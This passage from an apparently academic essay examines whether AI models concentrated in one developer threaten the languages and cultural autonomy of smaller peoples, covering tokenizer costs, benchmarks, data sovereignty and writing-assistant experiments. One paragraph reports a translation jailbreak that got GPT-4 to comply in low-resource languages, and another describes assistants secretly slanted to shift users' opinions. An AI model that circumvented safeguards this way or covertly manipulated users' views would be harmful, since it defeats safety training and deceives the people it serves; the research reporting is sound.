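A model's fluency in a language is a separate issue from the values in its advice. A model can write excellent Azerbaijani and still recommend a care home for the user's mother. Another might assume that she will live with her children, but explain this in Azerbaijani so poor that the family switches to Russian. More text and better raters would make a model fluent without necessarily changing its advice, which a written instruction can change even if the model's grammar stays the same. The groups with a complaint about language also differ from those with a complaint about values. Germans and Austrians share a written language, while Nigerians who agree about duties to parents may speak any of several hundred languages. A people could therefore have a good claim about its language even if every finding about embedded values turned out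 to be an artefact of the tests.

### Web text, tokens and English post-training

English accounts for more than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl, the public web archive that many developers use as a starting point for training data. Hindi, with some 600 million speakers, accounts for about 0.2%. A developer can train a model on the same Hindi pages several times, but repetition adds no new facts or expressions.

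The next inequality comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the fragments (tokens) a model processes. Most developers build one using byte-pair encoding.

1. The program starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, and a letter in most Indian scripts takes three.
2. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text and merges it into a new unit.
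3. It repeats this until it has a set number of tokens, about 200,000 in the tokenizer OpenAI uses for GPT-4o and GPT-5.

A tokenizer built from mostly English text soon merges letters into whole English words, but it may leave a rare script in pieces smaller than a letter. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 sentences that professional translators had put into the languages of India. They work for Havon AI, which has its own tokenizer, but anyone can repeat the count. On OpenAI's tokenizer, the average sentence takes 26.09 tokens in English, 5.01 times as many in Odia, and 13.72 times as many in Santali, which has its own script.

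The table shows what this means at GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million input tokens, assuming a context window of 128,000 tokens. The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once.

| Language | Tokens in the average sentence | Cost of reading a million such sentences | Sentences that fit in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 | $65 | 4,900 |
| Hindi | 41 | $102 | 3,100 |
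| Odia | 131 | $327 | 980 |
| Santali | 358 | $895 | 360 |

Answers also take longer in languages that need more tokens, because a model produces tokens one after another. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-service chatbot handling 100,000 conversations a month on GPT-4o would cost about 57,000 rupees in English and 284,000 in Odia.

The number of tokens Odia needs depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer from Sarvam, an Indian company, needs only 1.43 times as many tokens for Odia as for English, and 1.81 times as many for Santali. When OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the ratio for Marathi fell from 5.04 to 1.82, though the ratio for Santali rose slightly. Languages written in the Latin alphabet can also need more tokens than English. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports a ratio of 2.37 for Yoruba on GPT-4o's tokenizer, based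 on machine-translated programming lessons. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports 1.85 based on professional translations, which is probably a better guide to ordinary text.

A developer sets the tokenizer's vocabulary before pretraining, so an API customer cannot change it but can, at present, switch to another developer's model. Somide found that Amharic needs 7.36 times as many tokens as English with GPT-5's tokenizer, but 2.47 times as many with Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer. An Ethiopian company could therefore cut its token count for Amharic text by two-thirds by switching from GPT-5 to Gemma 4. Under a single developer, it would have to ask for a better tokenizer and wait for the next model.

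A model does not necessarily answer more accurately in languages that need fewer tokens. Across 15 African languages, Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between the extra tokens a language needs and GPT-4o's accuracy in it. Wolof needs only 1.52 times as many tokens as English, but GPT-4o averaged 37% on three tests in Wolof, against 59% in Amharic, probably because the model had seen very little Wolof. This doesn't show that companies can change tokenizers without losing quality, as Somide concludes, because the study compares languages within one model, and a company that wants a new tokenizer has to change models.

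Post-training adds a further gap. Developers write most of their sample answers and ratings in a few large languages, above all English, and rely on the trained behaviour carrying over to the rest. Yong, Menghini and Bach showed in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) that it often doesn't. They translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and GPT-4 complied with many that it had refused in English. A single developer that justifies its monopoly on safety grounds would therefore have its own reason to work in small languages.

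### Tests written locally and tests translated from English

The size of the gap in quality is hard to measure because so many tests are translations. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports that only 53% of the test sets it surveyed were originally created in the language they test. For the worst-served languages, about 20% of the test data is native.

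Translated tests can exaggerate the gap between a model's performance in English and in other languages. On one test that leading models almost solve in English, GPT-5 performed 17.6% worse in French and Gemini 2.5 Pro 15.2% worse. French has an enormous amount of text online, yet the models sometimes did worse in it than in Swahili, which suggests a fault in the test. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), which reports these figures, traces such distorted results to translation errors and details of scoring.

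Translated test questions can also hide gaps in a model's local knowledge. A model may answer questions about American history in perfect Odia but be unable to answer questions about Odisha. Hupkes and Bogoychev therefore collected questions from local people in 31 languages for MultiLoKo, a 2025 test. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports that, for some combinations of model and language, scores on these local questions differed from scores on translated ones by more than 20 percentage points. The review cautions that MultiLoKo did not separate the causes, which could include poor grammar, missing local knowledge and harder questions.

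*LoraxBench* (2025) used Indonesian material to test 20 of the country's 700 or more languages, including separate polite and familiar forms for three of them, and found substantial gaps. *Nsanku* (2026) tested translation in 43 Ghanaian languages, 42 of which had never appeared in a major translation benchmark. Most small languages have no results. If a single developer had a duty to serve every language, nobody could enforce that duty for languages in which its performance isn't measured.

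### Whether models work through English

A model passes text through dozens of layers of calculation, then turns the resulting numbers into a predicted word. Researchers can apply that last step to the numbers from a middle layer to see what word the model would predict if it stopped there. Schut, Gal and Farquhar used this technique, called the logit lens, on sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025). For words that carry meaning, the middle layers tended to produce something close to the English word, which later layers converted to the language of the sentence. They also pushed the models towards chosen content by adding numbers to the middle layers, which worked better when they computed those numbers from English text.

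*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found a similar shift to English in the middle layers, but larger models stayed closer to the user's language, and their accuracy fell as they did so. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that in a more recent reasoning model, well-resourced languages were closer to English than other languages were.

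The logit lens may exaggerate the role of English, a possibility that *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) examines. The lens can express a middle layer only as words in the model's vocabulary, where English is heavily represented, so a concept that belongs to no language might show up as an English word. The steering experiment is harder to dismiss because it changed what the models did, though the numbers used for steering may simply have been cleaner when they were derived from English.

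If the finding is right, a model that works through English might lose the distinction Māori makes between a "we" that includes the listener (*tātou*) and one that doesn't (*mātou*). But the same shared layers would also let a model trained on very little Odia use facts it learned from English to answer an Odia-speaking farmer's question about a crop disease. A speaker who objects to the influence of English on the model would therefore be objecting to part of what makes it useful in her language.

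### Switching, mixed dialects and the Greenlandic Wikipedia

A company that pays five times as much to answer in Odia as in English has a reason to offer English first. Per-token pricing can also affect which script people use. Arimbur and colleagues found that, on GPT-4's tokenizer, Telugu text in Latin letters took a quarter of the tokens it took in Telugu script. OpenAI's newer tokenizer has removed most of that difference. These figures show an incentive but don't measure how many people have responded to it. If many did, speakers could lose what Kymlicka calls a societal culture.

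Poor models can also mix the dialects of a language. The Seediq, an Indigenous people in the mountains of central Taiwan, have four dialect communities whose speech is labelled as one language. *The First Step Toward Ethical AI Edit* (2026), a post on the Wikimedia movement's blog, Diff, describes a workshop where participants asked Grok to translate a paragraph of Chinese into Seediq. Community members could understand the result, but it mixed features of different dialects, and a child learning from such text would pick up a mixture that no village speaks. This was a single demonstration, and the prompt did not name a dialect, so naming one might have helped.

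Bad text can also stay online for years. On 12 September 2025 the Wikimedia Language Committee agreed to close the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, and explained why in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Outsiders had filled the site with machine translations, first from experimental programs and later from tools such as Google Translate, and much of this text made no sense. The only active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic, spent his time finding and deleting the nonsense. The committee judged that the site risked harming the language and moved what was worth keeping to an incubator for future projects.

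Wikipedia is sometimes the largest body of online text in a small language, so developers train on it. A model trained on nonsense produces more nonsense, which enthusiasts then post to Wikipedia. The problem is not limited to Greenlandic. Volunteers on four African-language editions have estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles are uncorrected machine translations. A single developer would worsen this cycle, because every tool would repeat the same mistakes and users would have no rival model to check them against. But only that developer would be able to clean the text once for everyone.

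AI made Greenlandic Wikipedia worse, but it had few Greenlandic speakers to begin with. Eurac Research's *Greenland* links the case to the language's wider position in a country where public authorities often write legal documents in Danish and students go to Denmark for degrees. Elsewhere, machine translation has helped. A Basque editor quoted in Diff's *Wikimania 2026* (2026) credits it with helping small Wikipedias grow while leaving editors free to choose what to translate and what to write afresh. The National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* describes how staff build some articles from a database of facts and have ChatGPT summarise and translate others under detailed instructions. Basque and Welsh have institutions with many people who can read the output, whereas Greenlandic Wikipedia had one administrator.

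### Te Hiku Media and the control of recordings

In 2017 New Zealand's Māori Language Commission, Vodafone and Google asked the public for place names that people mispronounce, and planned an app to teach the correct pronunciations. After the campaign gathered more than 67,000 names, Google told its partners that its voice platform could not recognise te reo Māori, the Māori language. Waatea News (2022) reports that no app followed.

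Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five iwi (tribes) in the far north of the country, built the missing speech recognition. It had three decades of radio and video, much of it with elderly native speakers. Transcribed speech was scarcer, so in 2018 it ran a ten-day competition in which some 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of set phrases. The resulting system is 92% accurate, according to *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024), though a single figure is little guide to how well it handles fast speech or regional accents. The research money came from a settlement over Māori rights to radio spectrum, according to slides for a talk by Te Hiku's technology chief (Mahelona, 2022, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*).

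Companies then asked for the recordings, and Te Hiku turned them down. It follows the principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which nobody owns a community's language data outright. The community appoints guardians, who decide who may use the data and for what, and who must ensure that the community benefits. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, Te Hiku's licence forbids uses such as surveillance and discrimination, and Te Hiku trains only on material that speakers have agreed to give. When RNZ, the national broadcaster, joined the work in 2024, its *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) set out similar terms for its own recordings. Nobody may profit from access or reuse the material for anything else, and the partners must review how well the tools handle dialect.

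Refusal protected the archive but could not keep te reo out of other people's models. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser whose training data included 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the web. Te Hiku Media called Whisper "another case study in Colonisation" in a response linked from its *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*. The law offers communities little help. Michael Running Wolf, an engineer who builds tools for Native American languages, told the news site Context that a tribe's authority ends at its borders and that companies have no legal duty to pay communities for data or let them use the results.

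A Māori speaker may want to contribute recordings of her voice to a public dataset that anyone, including OpenAI, can use. If the guardians of Māori language data can stop her, they are restricting a member of the group, which is hard to justify under Kymlicka's test. Te Hiku avoids this problem by controlling only what people have entrusted to it.

It is also willing to share technology. Its Papa Reo project is a common platform on which smaller Indigenous communities can build speech tools while keeping their own data, and the New Zealand government is funding it for seven years, according to the Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Inuit developers in Canada also want community ownership, partly as a defence against malicious uses of AI, Baker (2026) reports in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*.

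### The case for pooling

Google's failed app supports Hasanov's complaint that the market neglects small languages. A duty to serve them, like a post office's duty to deliver to remote islands, would cost a public developer little compared with the models themselves. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports that Estonia spends close to €1 million a year on text collections, dictionaries and other language resources, and Lithuania almost €10 million. A developer that spent $10 million on each of 1,000 languages would spend $10 billion, or 1% of the trillion dollars MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost.

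Pooling also has technical advantages, because a shared model transfers knowledge from large languages to small ones. Where text is scarce, a developer can produce more by machine translation. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) did this for 36 languages, but it recommends using the translated text alongside native text, and the value of such text for the smallest languages is unproven. Caution seems right given what happened in Greenland. For the smallest languages, a developer needs people and recordings, and the recordings may belong to an organisation such as Te Hiku.

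A duty written by governments would probably favour governments' languages. The European Union, which spends heavily on translation, for decades gave full official status to Maltese but not to Catalan, which has many times more speakers but no member state of its own. Governments also fund languages for their own purposes. In 2022 Spain set aside €1 billion over five years for its languages, and Kayser-Bril reports that one explicit aim was to dominate AI services in Latin America.

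Robert Phillipson, a British linguist, would expect even a generous single developer to harm other languages. His *Linguistic Imperialism* (1992) argues that British and American agencies maintained the dominance of English in former colonies after independence. Aid paid for teachers and textbooks in English but not in local languages, and the resulting shortage of local-language material became a reason to teach in English. AI could repeat this cycle. Models work best in English, so users choose English, which produces more English data and makes the next model better in English. Joseph Bisong, a Nigerian linguist, replied in 1995 that Nigerians learn English for sensible reasons of their own and keep their other languages. His reply is convincing about individual motives but less so about the cycle, because a language can lose its place in schools and offices even when each person chooses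 sensibly.

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs wants English to spread as a common language. In *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), he observes that people in a mixed group tend to pick the language that excludes nobody, meaning the one in which the group's least fluent speaker does best. Increasingly, that is English. He welcomes this because the rich can always hire interpreters, while workers who want to organise across borders need to talk to each other directly. On this view, a model that works best in English is partly a benefit, because it gives people a reason to learn the language in which they can argue with the powerful.

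Van Parijs attaches two conditions to his case for English that other proponents often leave out. Native speakers don't have to study the common language, while everyone else spends years learning it, so he thinks native speakers owe compensation. He also holds that, as a matter of equal respect, each language community may make its own language compulsory in public schools and public life within its territory. A single developer could easily meet the first condition by charging its English-speaking members a levy to pay for other languages. To meet the second, it would have to keep its models good enough in the local language for a territory's schools and offices to run in it. Neither condition helps speakers of Romani, who have no territory. Good machine interpretation would weaken his case, since Finnish and Odia workers could then talk to each other without English, but they would depend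 on whoever ran the interpreter.

Van Parijs's conditions, like the duty to serve, are meant to ensure that languages work well and are respected. Kayser-Bril, however, reports that some Roma fear a model fluent in Romani would help the police listen to them. For them, better service would itself be harmful, and only a say over whether and how the developer uses their language would address that harm. Te Hiku's ban on surveillance rests on the same concern.

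A community's say over its recordings matters most before training begins. An archive can delete a recording in minutes, but once a developer has trained a model on it, the only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it. No developer will repeat a trillion-dollar training run because one village has withdrawn its consent.

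## When outside influence becomes a loss of cultural autonomy

The third premise of the cultural objection is that a model's defaults shape the cultures of the people who use it. Showing that a model has a cultural bias doesn't prove this, because people can read advice without taking it. Researchers have tested the premise on a small scale by giving people AI help with writing and checking whether it changed the text and sometimes whether it changed the writer's opinions.

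### Indian essays and Japanese emails

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to describe a favourite food, public figure and festival in English, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 participants chosen at random saw suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could accept with one key. The first food GPT-4o suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most Indians ignored these openings, but on average 53% of the characters in the Indian group's finished essays came from the model, compared with 42% for Americans. Indians who described Diwali without AI mentioned the worship of the goddess Lakshmi, while those with AI help tended to write about sweets, presents and family gatherings.

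The Indian and American essays became more alike when the writers used AI. Their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where identical texts score 1. Indians who used AI moved 0.22 standard deviations towards the style of unaided Americans, and Americans who used it moved 0.12 towards that of unaided Indians. A program trained to guess the writer's nationality from the leave emails was right for 83% of those written without AI and 60% of those written with it. Answering "Indian" every time would have been right about 55% of the time.

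The similarity test overstates the certainty of the result because it treats nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as separate observations, although only 118 people wrote them. GPT-4o also supplied about half the text, so some of the convergence is similarity within the model's own output. The experiment shows that the essays changed, but it doesn't show whether the writers did, because Agarwal and colleagues did not ask anyone to write unaided afterwards.

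In workplace emails, AI drafts can shift both Japanese and American writing styles. For *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each write three emails to a supervisor in their own language: one without AI, one from a blunt AI draft and one from a deferential AI draft. The researchers then counted apologies, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words. Without AI, the Japanese employees used more of these markers than the Americans. The blunt draft lowered the Japanese count by 3.70, while the deferential draft changed it by only 0.23. The deferential draft raised the American count by 4.90, while the blunt draft changed it by 0.53.

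The larger shift under the unfamiliar draft is unsurprising, because more than 85% of the words in the average email came from the draft. A draft far from the writer's usual style will therefore produce a large change. Sakai and colleagues had also picked the drafts for their contrast. When they prompted three current models in Japanese, all three wrote more deferentially than they did in English, so a Japanese employee would normally get a draft closer to their usual style. Changing the language adjusts the default here, but it did not do so for the survey answers that Wedgwood and colleagues collected.

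The American results suggest that the pull comes from having a common draft, whichever country's manners it follows. If a single developer replaced American defaults with Japanese ones, it would move the problem to American users.

### Opinions, and the word "delve"

A change of opinion would be better evidence of a changed culture than a change of style. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favour social media for some participants and criticise it for the rest. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. In a survey straight afterwards, 45% of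 them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant produced a shift of similar size in the other direction.

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, so few were copying blindly. Even when the assistant argued against participants' own views, only 30% of them noticed that it was unbalanced. A plausible explanation from *Reactive Writers* (2026) is that people who write with AI stop searching their memory for ideas and start judging and extending the ones on the screen. Writers can easily feel that an idea is their own once they have assessed and reworded it.

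The newest replication is Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues' *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, opinions again moved towards the assistant's. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, on subjects such as the death penalty, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias did not prevent the effect, and that suggestions moved opinions more than ready-written arguments did. Four of the researchers had also worked on the 2023 experiment, so an independent replication would still be valuable. Both studies used assistants built to take sides, so they are better evidence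 of what a developer could do on purpose than of what ordinary defaults do by accident.

Changes in speech are harder to explain as text copied from a chatbot. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, notably "delve", and *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) called it an open question whether the later rise of such words came from people using the tool or from a change in human language. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes containing unscripted talk for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), whose latest data run to April 2026. They compared each word with a blend of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" in 44% more episodes than this comparison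 predicted. In the last six months of data, they used it in 15% fewer episodes than predicted, while use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 native English speakers, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two words, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, but human partners vary, whereas millions of people talk to the same chatbot.

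### From three minutes to a generation

The evidence on individuals covers very short periods. Agarwal and colleagues and Sakai and colleagues measured the text people produced while using AI. In both opinion experiments, participants answered a survey in the same session, and AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reported that Jakesch's team was still studying how long the effects last. The podcast data cover more than three years, but they are limited to English words used by people who choose to speak in public, and they do not follow individual speakers over time.

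Claims that whole communities have started to write alike are even shakier. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) examined the usual measure, which turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. On two technical question-and-answer sites, similarity jumped after ChatGPT's release, but answers had also grown longer. When Liu and Shu swapped each answer for a random one of about the same length, the jump remained, which showed that the measure had picked up length. Their review included 12 studies of change over time, and none of those they could verify had corrected the similarity score for length.

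Randomised experiments are much more reliable, because both groups write under otherwise the same conditions. In a well-known experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who received an idea from AI produced stories more like one another's, and the result held up when Liu and Shu rechecked it. So AI help makes texts more alike in the laboratory, but it is unclear whether this has yet happened to the writing of any whole community.

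Even a lasting change in style would not by itself be a change in culture. Whether an Azerbaijani family looks after a grandmother at home depends on the size of the flat, the daughters' working hours and what the neighbours would think, as well as on anything a chatbot recommends. People also have to defend such decisions to relatives, which no experiment has required of its participants. A convincing test would introduce a model district by district and ask families in each, before and for several years after, whether adult children have a duty to care for their elders. It should include a second model with different defaults, to separate the effect of the first model's assumptions from the effect of having a chatbot at all.

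Current evidence supports the third premise well for what people write with AI and for their opinions minutes later. The premise is plausible for cultures over decades because small pressures in one direction can add up, though they can also provoke a reaction, as "delve" may have done. The evidence does not yet prove a loss of culture, so an objection that relies on such proof is premature.

### Why a group can lose by sharing the best source

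Reliance on one source can also harm a group without changing anyone's values. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simple labour market. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a more accurate algorithm. The two firms' staff make independent mistakes, but firms that use the algorithm get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

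Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. A firm's own staff identify the outstanding one 60% of the time, and the algorithm 80% of the time. Either one ranks her last if it fails to identify her.

If both firms rely on their staff, the first has a 60% chance of hiring her. If it misses her, the second also has a 60% chance, which adds 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, so the chance that one of them hires her is 84%. If both use the algorithm, that chance is only 80%, because when the algorithm misses her for the first firm, it also misses her for the second. Each firm is equally likely to go first, so each one's chance of hiring her is as follows.

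| Firm's method | Rival relies on its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 42% | 36% |
| The algorithm | 56% | 40% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whether its rival goes without it (56% against 42%) or uses it too (40% against 36%). So both adopt it, and each ends up with 40% instead of the 42% it had before. Together, they do best when only one of them uses it, because one firm or the other then hires the candidate 92% of the time.

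Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap, provided two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. The proof raises the algorithm's accuracy until a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well using the algorithm or relying on its own staff. A firm relying on staff would do better if its rival did too, so at that point both firms are worse off sharing the algorithm than if both relied on staff. In the example, this point is 75% accuracy. Above 84%, sharing the algorithm is better for everyone, so the trap exists only between the two.

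A defender of a single developer can therefore give a good reply, that the shared model should be made accurate enough. The losses may also be small, as they are in this kind of hiring market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that such a market can lose, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare".

Cultures do not compete for ideas as firms compete for staff, because two peoples can adopt the same idea. The model carries over best where communities face a common problem and can learn from each other. Suppose ten language communities each want a teaching method that keeps children speaking a small language. If each judges independently and is right 60% of the time, six will succeed on average, and the chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 10,000. If all ten follow one AI model that is right 80% of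 the time, eight will succeed on average, but there is a 20% chance that all ten fail. When communities judge independently, at least one almost always succeeds, and the others can copy it. For decisions that communities cannot observe or copy from each other, the shared AI model would be better.

### Influence, homogenisation and domination

People who object to the cultural effects of AI may be objecting to influence, homogenisation or domination. Influence means that ideas arrive from elsewhere. Homogenisation means that variety falls because people rely on the same source. Domination, as the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines it in *Republicanism* (1997), means that somebody has the power to interfere in others' choices at will, whether or not they ever use it. Pettit's example is a slave whose kind master may never give an unwelcome order. The slave is still unfree, because his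 situation depends on the master's continued goodwill.

A single developer's monopoly would not necessarily increase foreign influence. Azerbaijanis who now choose among American and Chinese chatbots get foreign assumptions from all of them, and a single developer that took advice from Baku might convey fewer. Homogenisation would probably increase, though how much depends on how different rival developers' models already are. Because homogenisation is a property of groups, a community may have grounds for complaint even when its individual users have none. *The convergence paradox* points out that each text in a set can become more creative while the set as a whole becomes less varied.

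Domination is the complaint that a monopoly most clearly makes worse. Companies already change their defaults without asking users. For example, OpenAI's later models used "delve" far less, and nobody outside the company had a vote on the change. That change was harmless, and users who disliked it could switch to a competitor, which would be impossible with only one developer. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the United States alone could probably change the rule on how the AI discusses marriage or elderly parents.

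It is less obvious that changing a default interferes with anyone's choices. Giving advice normally does not, and users can ask a model to assume something else. But Pettit counts manipulation as interference, including ways of shaping beliefs that bypass a person's reasoning. If, as the writing experiments suggest, most people do not notice a slanted assistant and warnings don't help, then whoever sets the slant has some power of this kind, and has rather more when an agent books the carer before anyone has discussed it.

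Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, argue that only the probability of interference reduces freedom. On their view, a developer that could rewrite a people's defaults but almost certainly never would is hardly a threat. Pettit's supporters answer that people who depend on another's goodwill adjust their behaviour to keep it. A culture ministry that had to stay on good terms with the developer might hesitate to criticise it, even if the developer had never threatened it. Pettit's own remedy is to make those who hold power answer to the people subject to it. This would allow a single developer in principle, but there would need to be a procedure through which Azerbaijanis could contest a default and sometimes win.

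### Tomlinson and Appiah on what people do with imports

The British sociologist John Tomlinson criticised an older version of the cultural objection in *Cultural Imperialism* (1991). He argued that its supporters saw American programmes being shown abroad and assumed that foreign viewers were absorbing American values. He drew on research by Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz, who had shown the American soap opera *Dallas* to small groups of viewers in Israel. In one episode a wife leaves her husband and moves in with her lover and his father. One Arab group agreed that she had gone back to her own father, which made more sense to them. Viewers in the study questioned what they saw and interpreted it using what they knew about families.

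Tomlinson also doubted that "cultural autonomy" is a coherent idea, because only agents can be autonomous and a culture is not an agent. This is a good reason not to treat Azerbaijani culture as if it had wishes. The objection is weaker against a claim made on behalf of a people, because a people can act collectively, for example by holding elections and running schools.

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who grew up in Ghana, defends cultural mixing in *Cosmopolitanism* (2006). He regards a pure culture as a contradiction in terms. The silk in Ghana's kente cloth came from Asia through European traders, and the traditional dress of Herero women in Namibia is based on the clothes of German missionaries. Appiah finds it condescending to suppose that people outside the West absorb foreign television uncritically. Like Waldron, he objects to preserving a way of life by trapping people in it.

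Both replies work well against complaints about influence, and the short life of "delve" supports them, but they were written about a world with many suppliers. Liebes and Katz's viewers interpreted *Dallas* with the help of relatives, religion and other stories, none of which came from the show's producers. A single developer's model might help to write both the local soap opera and the foreign one, summarise the newspaper's review, and answer a viewer's questions about the plot. The same source would then supply both the foreign soap opera and much of what viewers use to reinterpret it. People could still argue over dinner, so they would not lose every independent source of interpretation, but they would have less to draw on as more reading and writing passed through the model.

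The Herero dress complicates the argument for both sides. Missionaries were almost the only suppliers of European clothes, yet Herero women made the style their own, in colours the missionaries would not have worn. So a people can remake what a single supplier brings if they control how it is made. But German troops killed tens of thousands of Herero between 1904 and 1908. A people's creative use of what it receives is no evidence that its relation to the supplier is fair, and the domination complaint is about that relation.

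### A perfect mirror and a popular bias

Suppose a single developer surveyed Azerbaijanis every month and trained its model to express each opinion as often as they do. Suppose also that Azerbaijanis had no say in the arrangement and no other frontier model to use. The model would not introduce foreign values or reduce the variety of opinion, so the complaints about influence and homogenisation would not apply. The developer would still dominate Azerbaijanis, because it could stop the surveys at any time.

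A model that always mirrors a people's current distribution of opinion has another drawback. Peoples argue about how they should live, and some of their members want to change the majority's mind. Such a model would slightly favor the status quo, and Azerbaijanis would not have decided that it should. If that decision belongs to them, as Margalit and Raz's reasoning suggests, the cultural objection does not depend on the measurements of bias. But it is also less urgent than an objection about actual harm. Someone who believes that rival frontier projects risk catastrophe could reasonably accept such a model to avoid those projects.

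Suppose instead that Azerbaijanis can choose among ten models from independent developers, and nine in ten pick the same one because it writes the best Azerbaijani. That model treats care homes as normal. It has strong influence, and variety may well fall, but no developer dominates anyone as long as users can easily switch. On Kymlicka's view, any change in family life would be the families' own, so Hasanov could regret it but would have no claim against the developer.

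People can choose freely and still dislike where they end up. In the hiring example, both firms chose freely and both did worse. A language community could likewise come to rely on one model that each member had good reason to pick. Its government could respond as France does with songs on the radio, by paying for an alternative or reserving a place for one in schools. People also have to remain able to switch. If the nine less popular developers closed for lack of customers, Azerbaijanis would still use the same model and get the same advice, but its developer could now change that advice without losing them as users.

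## How far a shared model can be adapted, and who sets the limits

A people that depended on a single developer would have less to fear if it could change the shared model's answers itself. Premise 5 of the cultural objection is that adapting the model does not restore that control. Whether this is true depends on how deeply the model can be changed locally and who can undo the changes.

| Form of adaptation | What it can change | Who can switch it off |
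|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Tone, assumptions and defaults in one product | The developer, by overriding it |
| Local documents supplied at the time of use | The facts and rules the model can consult | The developer, by closing the API |
| Fine-tuning (further post-training) | Habits of answering in every conversation | The developer, by retiring the underlying model |
| Continued pretraining on local text | Fluency and background knowledge | The developer, unless the community holds the weights |
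| Holding the weights | Everything except the original pretraining | Nobody outside, though the holder still needs chips |

### Instructions and local documents

A written instruction is text that the model receives before the user's question. A ministry in Baku could use one to tell the model that most of its users regard caring for parents as a family duty. At GPT-4o's price, adding a 500-token instruction to a million questions costs $1,250.

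In the 2024 edition of their study, Tao and colleagues tested cultural prompting, a simple way to adapt a model. They instructed GPT models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. With GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, this brought the answers closer to the country's place on the map of the world's cultures for 71% to 81% of 107 countries and territories. For the other 20 to 31, it made no difference or made the match worse.

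This is compatible with the much smaller improvement that Wedgwood and colleagues found in newer models. The map uses only averages, so a model does well on it by moving in roughly the right direction. Wedgwood and colleagues compared the whole spread of answers, so a model that gives every Azerbaijani the same opinion does badly.

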